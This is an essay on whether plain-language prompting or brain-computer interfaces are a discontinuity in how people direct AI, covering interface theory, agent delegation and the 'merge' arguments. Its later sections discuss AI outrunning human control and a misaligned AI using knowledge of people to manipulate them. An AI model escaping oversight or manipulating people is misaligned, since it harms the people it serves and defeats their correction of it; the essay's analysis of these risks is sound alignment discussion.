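# Directing Very Capable AI by Plain Language and by Thought: Is It a Discontinuity?

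## How people direct computers, and what a discontinuity would be

People direct a computer through a control channel, the route by which an intention reaches the machine. Typing, speaking and pointing with a mouse are all control channels, and a small number of people with paralysis use an implant that turns brain activity into words or cursor movements. For most of the history of computing, people had to put their wishes into a form the machine could process, such as a program, a command or a click on a menu. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text in reply, work from ordinary sentences. A person can now write what they want in roughly the words they would use with a colleague and get back an essay or a working program.

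Opinions differ on how big a change this is. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen counts it as only the third way of directing computers in the history of computing. Others expect the real break to come later, with a direct link to the brain. Still others see no break at all. They think the channel has changed gradually, and that most of what seems new about directing machines comes from the machines becoming more capable. Judging between these views requires a clear account of what directing a machine involves, and a definition of "break" strict enough that a claim can fail it.

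### One loop of direction

Suppose someone has to give a toast at a friend's retirement party and wants a computer's help. They start with a goal, which is a toast the guests will like. They express something to the computer, which interprets it and carries out some operation. Then they judge the result and, usually, repeat the process.

In the classic account of this loop, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman listed seven stages: a person establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions, executes it, perceives what the system did, interprets that, and evaluates it against the goal. The person performs all seven. The list has no stage at which the machine works out what the person meant, presumably because a given key press had one meaning on the machines of the time.

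*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs that make the loop laborious. The gulf of execution runs from the person's goals to the state of the system. Someone typing the toast in a word processor knows that they want the last line in larger type, but has to find the control that does it. The gulf of evaluation runs from the state of the system back to the goals, and its size is the work it takes to see what the machine has done and whether it helped. On this account, a good interface narrows both gulfs, and it feels "direct" to the extent that crossing them takes little mental effort.

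A language model nearly closes the gulf of execution, since the user has no control to find. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that this exposes the difficulty of forming an intention in the first place, which earlier interface research mostly took for granted. In their example, a person types "Write a toast for Taylor" and the model produces one, but it will probably be bland because the request doesn't mention that Taylor is the speaker's best friend, is retiring and plays golf, or that the toast should last about five minutes and get a laugh.

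The gulf of envisioning is their name for the distance between what a person first has in mind and a prompt (the text given to the model) that will get a good result. It lies early in the loop, between the goal and its expression, and has three parts:

- The capability gap: the person does not know what the model can do, and so what task to set it.
- The instruction gap: they do not know how to put the task into words that work.
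- The intentionality gap: they do not know what to expect of the output.

Older interfaces showed people more of what the computer could do. Anyone who sees a button marked "Bold" learns that bold type is available, while an empty text box gives no such hint.

The paper makes a theoretical argument and does not measure how wide the gulf is. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still treat the gulf as a core design problem. They write that people consistently leave needed detail out of their prompts, but the study they cite dates from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. Subramonyam and colleagues also suspect that language models widen the gulf of evaluation, because the same request can produce different outputs and someone has to check them. This matters a lot for a long computer program but hardly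 at all for a toast, which the speaker can judge by reading it through.

### From batch jobs to agents

The same toast shows how the division of labour between person and machine has changed. The early computers of the 1950s ran jobs in batches. A user punched a program and its data onto cards, handed over the deck and came back, often hours later, for the printout. If there was a mistake on a card, the user found out only then. To print a toast this way, the user would have had to supply every word and every layout instruction, and the machine would only have done the printing.

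Typed commands removed most of the wait. The user enters one instruction and sees the result before entering the next, but has to know each command's name and exact form. In a paper on the layers of an interface, Nielsen gives Unix as the usual example of this style, and the Finder, the Macintosh's file-handling program, as that of the graphical style that followed.

In a graphical interface the user points at things on the screen and moves them. As Hutchins and colleagues put it, the user performs the actions of interest instead of describing them. The machine now supplies a picture of the work, a visible list of possible operations and an easy way to reverse them. Our speaker can drag the joke from the second paragraph to the first, but still has to write it. Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad had most of these features in 1963, about twenty years before they reached the public.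 Hutchins and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the expense of computers powerful enough to run such an interface.

When people make a request in plain language, they give the occasion and a few wishes, and the machine supplies the words. Some earlier systems also accepted ordinary language, but each served one function, such as finding the nearest coffee shop. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes current systems from older ones, which compared a request with a set of predefined plans or actions. Current systems receive requests that fit no such set, and they often have to proceed while what the person wants is still partly unsettled.

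An agent is an AI system that goes further, carrying out many steps towards a goal with little or no human input in between. It does this using a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to receive instructions. The speaker could ask an agent to organise the whole party, and it would write to the guests, find a date, book a room and draft the toast. The person specifies the goal, the budget and whatever the agent must not do, and the agent plans and does the work. As with a batch job, the person hands over the task, waits and looks at the result, but the batch user had written out every step.

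In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early graphical office computer, Johnson and Roberts thought that graphical interfaces encourage people to see computers as tools, whereas natural language encourages people to see them as assistants, agents or coworkers. They wondered which approach users would come to prefer.

The move from commands to graphics mainly changed how people asked for operations that computers could already perform. The move to plain language changed both how people asked and what the computer could do with the request. A 1985 computer with a text box for English sentences still could not have written a good toast. We therefore cannot tell from this history alone how much of the gain came from the new way of asking rather than from more capable computers.

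### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, and a trained model called the decoder turns it into text, speech, cursor movement or other commands. The electrodes can sit on the scalp, which requires no surgery, or inside the skull. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) distinguishes implants that penetrate the cortex (the brain's outer layer) from those that lie on its surface and those that sit in a vein of the brain. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* (Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal) reports that trials in people go back to 1998 and aim to restore movement, sensation or speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve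 cells behind voluntary movement, has spoken through his implant during two years of independent daily use.

Very few people have an implant. A 2025 systematic review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, found 80 separate participants in published studies worldwide. By December 2026, about 120 people in China alone had lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. Fourteen people had by then received a commercial version of NEO, which helps people with spinal injuries in the neck regain some hand movement and was the first implant of this kind that a regulator approved for sale. In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves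 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November 2026 the company announced permission to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage that could support an application for approval. These counts overlap in places and use different definitions, but a world total in the low hundreds seems about right. Devices that need no surgery are far more common, with at least several hundred thousand users in China, according to Yicai Global.

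A BCI replaces the hand or the voice at one step in directing a computer, when the person expresses what they want. The person still has to form the goal and judge the result, and whatever receives the signal (a cursor, a speech synthesiser, possibly a language model) still has to act on it. Ram and colleagues distinguish requests that name an end state, a concrete operation, or individual movements and clicks. Plain language lets people ask for end states. An implant that steers a cursor works mostly at the level of movements, while one that decodes attempted speech can carry any request that a voice can.

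### What counts as a discontinuity

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. A moderate discontinuity is between 10 and 100 years of progress arriving at once, and a large one is at least 100 years. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word for almost any change that felt sudden.

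If progress has run at *r* units a year, and a new development beats the last record by *g* units after *t* years, the discontinuity is *g*/*r* − *t* years. In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years earlier, and progress had run at two units a year. A development that reaches 800 units makes 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years, which is just short of large. Some past discontinuities were much larger. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a discontinuity of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic.

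An invention is discontinuous only on a particular measure, so a claim of discontinuity needs to name the measure. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts found no clear sign that they represented progress in cost-effectiveness, though its evidence for this was weak.

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at one time, yet in that time programs went from losing to good human players to beating all of them. Anyone who ignored the field for a decade would have been shocked, but people following the trend could have seen the change coming. The distinction matters largely because people can prepare for a steep trend if they watch it, while a real jump leaves them no time.

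A discontinuity is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, so the size of jump required depends on how fast things were already improving. For example, a new interface might double what people get done with a given AI system. If that quantity had been growing by 3 percent a year, the doubling would equal more than 23 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity. If it had already been doubling every year, the interface would bring forward only one year of progress, well below the threshold. Because AI improves so quickly, a change can be very useful without coming close to being a discontinuity.

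Some claims of a break concern a change in kind rather than quantity. Describing a result to a machine may be a different sort of activity from operating it, or an assistant may be a different sort of thing from a tool. Such a change could be real and important even if no measure jumped. But counting years cannot then confirm or refute it, and calling it a discontinuity in the sense used here would be confusing.

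The question is whether a new way of directing the AI, with its abilities held fixed, could bring ten or more years of progress at once on some measure of what people can get it to do. Suitable measures might be the time a person needs to get a task done to a given standard, or the share of people who can get it done at all.

Sometimes it is easy to change the interface while holding a system's abilities fixed. The lecture slides *Gulf of Execution and Evaluation* contrast an ordinary online purchase, which takes nine steps from filling the cart to confirming the order, with Amazon's 1-Click ordering. If the shop and its goods are the same in both cases, any difference is due to the interface. The same is true of one language model that people reach by keyboard, microphone or implant. Plain language is harder to isolate, because understanding a sentence is itself one of the model's abilities,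 and the interface can't work without it. The fairest comparison available is probably between a model behind a menu of fixed functions and the same model behind an open text box, with only the difference between the two credited to the change in interaction.

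## The view that stating goals in plain language is the break

### Three paradigms

According to *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023), people had directed computers in only two ways before systems such as ChatGPT: batch processing, from around 1945, and command-based interaction, in which user and computer take turns, from around 1964. Nielsen counts typed commands, the Macintosh and the smartphone as command-based. Clicking a menu item gives a command just as typing one does, so on his count the graphical interface improved an existing paradigm rather than starting a new one.

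Nielsen calls the third paradigm intent-based outcome specification. The user says what result they want and leaves the procedure to the computer. Nielsen asked Microsoft's image generator for a pulp science fiction cover showing a spacesuited cowboy on an airless world with two red moons, and got four pictures within seconds. He thinks the same job would have taken hundreds of commands in the 2021 version of Photoshop. He writes that the new paradigm "completely reverses the locus of control", meaning that the computer now chooses the steps instead of the user.

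Nielsen had doubts about the chatbots of the day. He disliked the space suits in his picture and had no good way to fix them. He thought half the population of rich countries probably could not write well enough to get good results, and he expected future systems to keep many graphical controls. He still claimed that the kind of interaction had changed. He did not name any quantity that had jumped, so he could be right about the paradigm even if no measure showed a discontinuity.

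### From operator to supervisor

Nielsen restated the argument in March 2026 with a different emphasis. In *Intent by Discovery* he writes that the most important thing about AI as an interface is that it changes the user from an operator to a supervisor, not that it chats in natural language. An operator forms a plan and carries it out through the controls, while a supervisor hands over the execution and part of the planning, so the system picks subgoals, schedules actions and deals with exceptions. Nielsen compares this to managing a chauffeur instead of driving the car.

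On this account, a wish in plain English is a usable intent only if it includes constraints on acceptable behaviour and a "delegation boundary", which sets what the system may do on its own. "Plan my Chicago trip" leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options.

He also gave up the assumption that people know what they want when they start. In what he calls "intent by discovery", they work it out along the way by reacting to alternatives, keeping the parts they like and exploring nearby options. A Google DeepMind study, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), gave him some support. It followed 11 mathematicians who used an AI system to search for new constructions, and found that their goals took shape as results came in. Nielsen's commentary on the study, *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and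 AI Boundary Objects*, gives a business example. A manager who asks an agent to "improve customer retention" may not have decided whether that means fewer cancellations, more revenue this quarter or less annoyed customers, and the agent could do good work or harm depending on the answer.

Nielsen, the best-known proponent of this view, now wants designers to abandon the chat box as the default, and expects the need to write a prompt to disappear eventually. So he no longer thinks plain language is the essential part of the break.

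### The case for a break

The case for a break, as its various supporters make it, rests on four premises:

- People have no machine vocabulary to learn.
- Anyone who can speak can direct a computer.
- One request can span many programs.
- The machine chooses the procedure.

If all four hold, getting a machine to do what you want has become easier for most people and most tasks at once. It is hard to think of an earlier interface that did this.

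The premise about vocabulary is the most secure. Processor codes, typed commands, programming languages and the fields of a form all limit the user to terms that someone else defined. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* that "we're now programming computers in English". In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), he gives the example of installing a program. Developers used to write a script for this, which grew very complicated because it had to cover many kinds of computer. Now they can give the user ordinary text to paste to an agent, which inspects the user's machine and works out what to do.

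The claim that anyone can direct a computer is less well supported. *What's Software 3.0?*, Hugging Face's summary of the 2025 talk, concludes that "everyone is a programmer because everyone speaks natural language". Karpathy himself makes the narrower claim that "vibe coding", his term for building software by describing it and trusting the result, raises the floor of what everybody can do. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison says that one of the great misconceptions about AI is that these tools are easy to use effectively, and that using them well takes every bit of his 25 years of experience. These claims are compatible, because writing a good request is much harder than simply making one.

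Bill Gates made this argument about switching between programs in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* (November 2023). He pointed out that a word processor can help draft a business proposal but can't send an email, schedule a party or buy cinema tickets, so the user has to pick a different app for each task. He predicted that within five years you would "simply tell your device, in everyday language, what you want to do".

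The best example of the machine choosing the procedure is probably an app that Karpathy built and then decided should not exist. It took a photo of a restaurant menu, read the names of the dishes, generated a picture of each and laid out the menu again with the pictures added. He later saw that Google's Gemini model could produce the finished image from the photo and a single sentence asking for pictures of the dishes on the menu, so none of the steps he had designed were necessary. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) provides a more extreme case from research. It reprints prompts that set large groups of agents to work on papers and formal proofs. The prompts give a scope, a limit on the number of agents and rules for checking results, but they do not specify what to prove or how to prove it.

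### Language or delegation

These premises support two different claims, which people often treat as one. The first is that the break is in the channel, because computers now accept the language people already speak. People still use the same keyboard, but they can convey far more of what they mean with it. The second is that the break is in people's role, because they now delegate work they used to do step by step.

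Either change can happen without the other. Nielsen's 2023 article gives a good example of language without delegation, though he uses it for another purpose. A driver can unlock a car by turning a key, which is a command, or by saying "I want the car to be unlocked", which he counts as specifying an outcome. But the car has nothing to work out in either case. Conversely, someone who presses the start button on a robot vacuum cleaner delegates the whole job without using language.

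Delegation to computers is also an old research topic, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes, though earlier software agents had only a fixed set of actions. Plain language matters because it lets people delegate tasks that no designer planned for, such as organizing a retirement party.

Late 2025 was close to a natural experiment for programmers, because their role changed while they continued to instruct models in plain language. Willison dates the change to November, when GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released. He describes them as only incrementally better than their predecessors. But the earlier models had written code that mostly worked but needed close attention, while the new ones did what he told them almost all of the time. Karpathy noticed the same thing in December. He kept asking for more, the code kept coming out fine, and he couldn't remember when he had last corrected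 it.

Both men wrote requests in English before and after the change. They are expert programmers recalling their own experience, in a field where it is unusually easy to see whether the output works, so we can infer little from their accounts about how far other people's roles have changed. The accounts are still good evidence that better models can turn an operator into a supervisor when the interface stays much the same.

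Better models do not automatically get more autonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that people set how much an agent can do alone when they deploy it. Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and The Decoder reports that the models could handle more autonomy than they got in practice. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. According to Anthropic, the typical stretch of independent work lasted only about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months.

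In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon (2026) found that people differ widely in how much they delegate. The 73 participants carried out tasks in one app, either by clicking, mainly through an AI assistant, or with a free choice of both. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant, and people did not systematically avoid delegating the riskier actions. The assistant saved them clicks and scrolling but did not clearly make them faster.

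So a person's role depends partly on trust and habit, but the AI's abilities limit how much the person can delegate. Nobody can supervise a system that can't do the work, however well it understands the request. If the break is the move to delegation, it is therefore not a change in interaction alone. It might be if the break is the use of plain language, but the shift that Karpathy and Willison describe is no evidence for that, because they were already using plain language.

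### Lee on interfaces and alignment

Linus Lee, who designs and builds software for working with ideas, thinks the interface matters in its own right for a different reason. In *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), written about six months before ChatGPT came out, he argued that designing interfaces is part of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values.

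He argued that the way people guide an AI matters more as the AI becomes more capable. People can convey their goals and values only through an interface, and much is lost if that interface is coarse. Capabilities were advancing quickly while interfaces had barely changed, so he expected the problem to get worse. His example was the text of about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) that Google's researchers used to start conversations with their model Gopher. They used much of it to tell the model to be truthful, respectful and inclusive, through the same text box as everybody else.

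In a short note from the same days, Lee compared interfaces to mathematical notation: "A mathematician without the interface of modern notation is powerless." He didn't think chat was a good interface to AI ("Chat isn't it"). A prompt, in his view, takes a long time to write, holds limited information and can't be adjusted smoothly the way a dial can. Lee wanted software to represent ideas as objects, much as it represents documents as files. People can drag a file around, see at a glance what type it is and sometimes find out where it came from. He admitted he didn't know what the equivalent for a thought would look like.

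The argument has held up in part. Chat is clearly a poor fit for some things. In an example from Litt's *Is chat a good UI for AI?* (2025), a wizard starts to recite the route down a mountain turn by turn, and the pupil soon interrupts to ask about a map. The complaint about fine control looks weaker now. Willison says that he can tell current models to rename one variable or add a line in a particular place, and that this is faster than typing the change himself. Lee seems to have blamed the interface for something that was partly a limitation of the models. The objects he proposed for ideas are still mostly missing, though. Ram and colleagues found that many systems retain a person's intent from one exchange to the next, but that few turn it into something the person can open, correct and reuse.

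Lee has since changed his mind about chat. In *Updates on 2024/5/17*, he writes that he used to see it as a primitive stage, but now expects conversation and richer interfaces to coexist and both improve. By then he had built a chatbot that edited his records when he asked it to by text message, without asking for approval. At first he checked the database after every exchange, but he stopped within hours because, he says, the system had a high rate of success.

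If Lee's original argument is right, it gives only limited support to the view that plain language is the break. It implies that interfaces could matter enormously without any change to the model, but also that the text prompt is a crude interface and the big gain is still to come. The design studio Big Medium similarly predicts that better interfaces will each "feel like a leap in AI capability" even when the models stay the same. Big Medium offers no measurements to support this guess about how people will react.

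### "People still type into a box"

Ted Johnson, a co-founder of the conversational AI company JoinIn AI, thinks much less has changed than Nielsen supposes. In the talk that became AI Engineer's *The Prompt Is Still a Punch Card* (2026), he distinguishes the channel (the physical medium) from expression (the range of meaning it can carry) and protocol (the rules of the exchange). Language models enormously widened expression, but people still type a complete request, submit it, wait, inspect the result and try again, as they did with punched cards.

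Johnson thinks shorter waits don't change this, because the system still can't take part while the person is working out what to ask. He doesn't think voice input changes it either. His co-founder once asked a voice assistant about a basketball game and then pretended to greet Johnson at the door, and the assistant answered as if the greeting were meant for it. Johnson's company sells software meant to handle such situations, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But Nielsen concedes much of it, and describes the long waits for today's agents as a revival of batch processing.

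The resemblance to batch processing is mainly in the timing, however, since people no longer have to work out every step in advance. Johnson doesn't deny this, and he grants that the range of expression grew enormously. His objection seems to be that the change is incomplete.

A more damaging objection is that "what, not how" misdescribes the way people use these systems. On the programmers' forum Future of Coding, one participant in a discussion of Nielsen's article rejected the phrase as a way to distinguish AI from graphical software. This has some merit, because a user who clicks "Print" also specifies a result and leaves the procedure to the machine.

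People who direct agents also give them detailed instructions about how to do the work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed experienced programmers, who described prompts full of file names, function names, error messages and coding plans. One said it was sometimes necessary to spell out the steps. Despite his enthusiasm, Karpathy wants people to work out a very detailed specification with the agent. When users of his menu app bought credits, his agent tried to match payments to accounts by email address, which fails whenever someone pays with a different address from the one they signed up with. He had to know enough to ask for a unique identifier for each user.

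The best reply is that the difference between saying what to do and saying how to do it is a matter of degree, and that people can now choose the level of detail for each request. Someone who asks for unique identifiers makes one decision and leaves hundreds of others to the agent. Nielsen's 2026 account is consistent with this, because many instructions about method can count as constraints on the outcome. The prompts for agent swarms also fit that account, since they regulate the process in some detail but leave the mathematics entirely to the agents.

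But a person can safely leave out only what the AI will fill in well. Karpathy had to specify the identifiers because his agent had made a bad choice, and with a better agent he could have typed a shorter request into the same text box. The reply therefore saves Nielsen's account by making it depend on delegation, and thus on what the AI can do, but it doesn't show that plain language was a break by itself.

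## The view that a direct link to the brain would be the break

Someone who directs an AI in plain language still has to type or speak the words. Some of the best-known people in technology think this is the limit that matters, and that the real break will come when a device connects the brain directly to the AI. They often call the result "the merge".

The argument has three premises. The first is that people express themselves far more slowly than they think. The second is that an implant or similar device could raise that speed by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or more. The third is that a link that fast would keep people relevant to AI systems more capable than they are, or even in control of them.

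The first two premises are about speed, and measurements could settle them. But both could be true without making much difference to how people direct AI. A faster input device would be a break only if the third premise were also true, and that depends mostly on what kind of AI the person is directing.

### Musk's argument

Elon Musk gave the fullest version of this view in conversations with the blogger Tim Urban for *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 Wait But Why essay. Urban describes the brain as having two layers. The limbic system produces drives such as hunger, and the cortex does most of the thinking. Musk wanted to add a "tertiary layer", a personal AI running in the cloud and reached through an implant. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he told Urban. People say "I'm hungry" even though the hunger comes from their limbic system, and in the same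 way, someone whose AI layer had just solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves.

In Musk's view, whether this happens depends on bandwidth, the amount of information the link carries per second. Typing on a phone with two thumbs is slow, and a fast AI has little reason to wait. He thinks a slower link makes the AI more separate from the person and more likely to turn on people. Those who did not merge would end up useless or something like a house cat, which he called a good outcome.

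Musk also had a political argument for the link. He feared that a small group would monopolise AI, and he wanted billions of people, each joined to an AI of their own, to make decisions about the future together. He thought that if everyone had this power, no one person could do too much damage. But this hardly requires an implant, because people can also reach their own AI systems through a keyboard.

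Urban objected that even a linked brain would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that a link wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". So he was making a strong claim, that with enough bandwidth the AI becomes part of the person and leaves no separate system to control, and a weak one, that more bandwidth is better than less. The strong claim made sense to Urban one night, but the next day it stopped making sense to him again while he was trying to explain it to a friend.

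Musk still makes the weak claim. In September 2026 he told the Chinese broadcaster CCTV that people communicate at no more than about 100 bits per second while computers exchange trillions, and that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment of people and machines. Without it, he said, an AI would find talking to us like talking to a tree. The financial news site 每经网 reported these remarks in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), and 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) adds that he admits present devices fall far short of the bandwidth he has in mind.

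Musk seems to have much less faith in the strong claim than he did. In an October conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said it would be infeasible for humans to stay in control of everything once machines far outpace biology. He expects a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He now hopes that training AI to seek the truth and be curious will lead it to find human civilisation worth keeping. Such an AI might be good to have, but people would not be directing it. In a December interview, which the same site published under a title with the same opening (虎嗅网, *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026), he said that humans may only be the boot loader (the small program that starts up a computer) for digital superintelligence.

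### What Altman and Kurzweil expect

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for a merge on different grounds in *The Merge* (2017). He wrote that two species that both want to be the dominant one will come into conflict, so it would be better for humans and AI to form one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His argument doesn't depend on bandwidth, and the merge he described could take many forms, from electrodes plugged into the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot.

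If friendship with a chatbot counts as a merge, plain language could produce one without an implant. Altman also thought the merge had already begun, with phones and social media, and would be gradual. He reported that most guesses for its date fell between 2025 and 2075, and he expected it sooner than most people did. He was not predicting a discontinuity as defined here.

A merge also might not end the conflict, because two parties that communicate very quickly can still want different things. Altman's argument depends on the link giving the person and the AI the same goals, and he did not explain how it would.

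Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has held the view longest. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. R&D World reports that he expects intelligence to "expand a millionfold" by then. Kurzweil sees the merge mainly as a way for people to become more than they are, whereas Musk wanted it as protection.

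Musk told Urban that healthy people could be using the technology in 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027, though he said this depended on regulators and on how well the devices worked for people with disabilities. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied that it was not going to happen. As of December 2026, near the end of that period, Neuralink is still testing its implants in people with serious medical conditions.

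### Merge Labs and Subsense

In January 2026 Merge Labs, a company on Altman's side of the argument, raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment on the grounds that technology becomes more powerful and more useful each time people get a more direct way to express intent. That claim is about interfaces in general, and the announcement doesn't argue that a brain link would keep people in control. OpenAI also expects AI to work out what people intend from "limited and noisy signals". If so, a good part of the benefit would come from the AI guessing well.

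Alex Blania, another co-founder, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that he had come to see such a device as "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). He reasoned that the device would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience.

The company's first idea is to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, while the most aggressive electrodes reach only a few millimetres. Proteins inside the neurons would strengthen the signal. Getting them there would presumably take a gene therapy, and no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years. The founders had interviewed a wide range of scientists beforehand and concluded that nothing then in existence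 was on the path to what they wanted, which would include Neuralink's work.

In September, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company in Palo Alto. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement, and he described external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), users would take in charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense has raised $27 million. It is experimenting on mice, and the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

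The view has wealthy and serious backers. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. This is evidence of what investors believe, but neither company has demonstrated a high-bandwidth link in a person.

The reasons given for merging with machines have changed too. In 2017 both Musk and Altman presented the merge as a way for humanity to survive or keep its place, while companies in 2026 talk mostly about usefulness and experience. The Nation (2026) contrasts Altman's recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" with his older prediction that people would design their own descendants. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* still defends the older reason, arguing that people will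 probably need an accelerated fusion with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world.

*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) has the most ambitious timetable, predicting that thought will be the main way people talk to AI within a couple of years. Bashkansky's new employer, Conduit, is a smaller company that wants to turn thoughts into text with a device that requires no surgery.

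### Values or commands

The most useful examination of the third premise is niplav's (2021) blog post *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, though niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment. niplav collected the arguments on both sides after looking for a written account of how brain implants would help with alignment and finding nothing satisfactory. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented that Urban's essay was the best case he had seen, though it hadn't convinced him. niplav then read the essay and added a reply to it, but wasn't convinced either.

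Some arguments in favour say that a direct link could make people smarter. An implant might let them look up facts in the middle of a conversation, or hold eleven items in mind at once instead of about seven. Smarter researchers might then solve alignment by ordinary means. But the researchers who make AI more powerful would probably buy the same implants, so safety work would not speed up relative to the rest of the field. niplav allows for one exception, in which a company that cares about alignment gets far ahead and supplies implants only to safety researchers.

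Other arguments concern how a person would direct an AI through the implant. In one arrangement that niplav considers, the AI shows the person a set of possible outcomes, the person signals how desirable each one is, and the AI pursues those rated highest. In another, the person takes over the part of the AI's thinking most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leaves short-term planning to the AI. Or the person might override what the AI is about to do.

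niplav's main objection is that a person with a keyboard can probably do all of this already. They can rate outcomes, rewrite a plan or stop a program. An implant would let them do it faster, and doing something much faster can sometimes amount to doing something new, as niplav concedes. But if no kind of interaction yet makes an AI safe, then speeding up the interaction won't make it much safer.

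A link would offer something new if it could carry a person's values without the person having to express them. niplav thinks this unlikely, because the brain probably doesn't keep ultimate goals separate from habits and ideas about how to achieve those goals. A more modest hope is that an implant could pick up reactions that people never put into words, which would give an AI more evidence about what they want.

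Bashkansky imagines how this could work in a scene set in 2027, where she puts on a headband and looks through the work an AI agent did overnight. The labels on a plot confuse her, and the style of the first paragraph annoys her. The decoder turns these vague reactions into requests to relabel the plot and rewrite the paragraph, and sends them without her having to do anything.

That would be very convenient, but it conveys how someone feels about what they are looking at, which is much less than their values. The agent can't tell from her annoyance at a paragraph whether she would, on reflection, want the experiment to continue. People also have many reactions they would disown a minute later. And in the scene, the decoder relies partly on what she is generally likely to say, so some of the "intent" comes from the model. When she briefly thinks about the next day's lunch while making coffee,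 the agent decides she might like an updated plot for it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk, raised a more general problem. In a remark quoted under niplav's post, he argued that the plan "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an essay in favour of enhancing humans, similarly argues that an AGI that is trying to help you will understand you very well when you speak, while one that isn't has no use for a better account of what you want, except perhaps to manipulate you.

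This is mostly right, but it overlooks the intermediate case of an AI that is willing to do what people want but wrong about what that is. More information about their reactions could then help, and might reveal mistakes they wouldn't think to mention. But the AI could ask them instead, and nobody has shown that reading the brain would work better. For most tasks, it also seems like too much trouble.

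### Whether the slower partner can steer

If people manage 100 bits per second and computers a trillion, as Musk says, then computers are ten billion times faster. An implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave computers ten million times faster.

The gap also grows. niplav points out that an implant gives a constant advantage. If it makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as fast or twice as intelligent. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold improvement would be gone after about ten doublings, which would take ten years if AI's speed or intelligence doubled every year. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that someone who can send a thousand times more information can also supervise a thousand times more work.

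A slow partner may still be able to steer a fast one. A passenger can direct a chauffeur with very little information, such as a street address. Musk's comparison with the brain is meant to make the same point, since the limbic system strongly influences the more sophisticated cortex. niplav thinks the comparison is misleading because those two parts of the brain aren't related in the way a person and a more intelligent system with different goals would be. The chauffeur example has the same limitation. It works only if the chauffeur is willing to go where the passenger asks, so a slow channel may be enough to direct an AI that is similarly willing.

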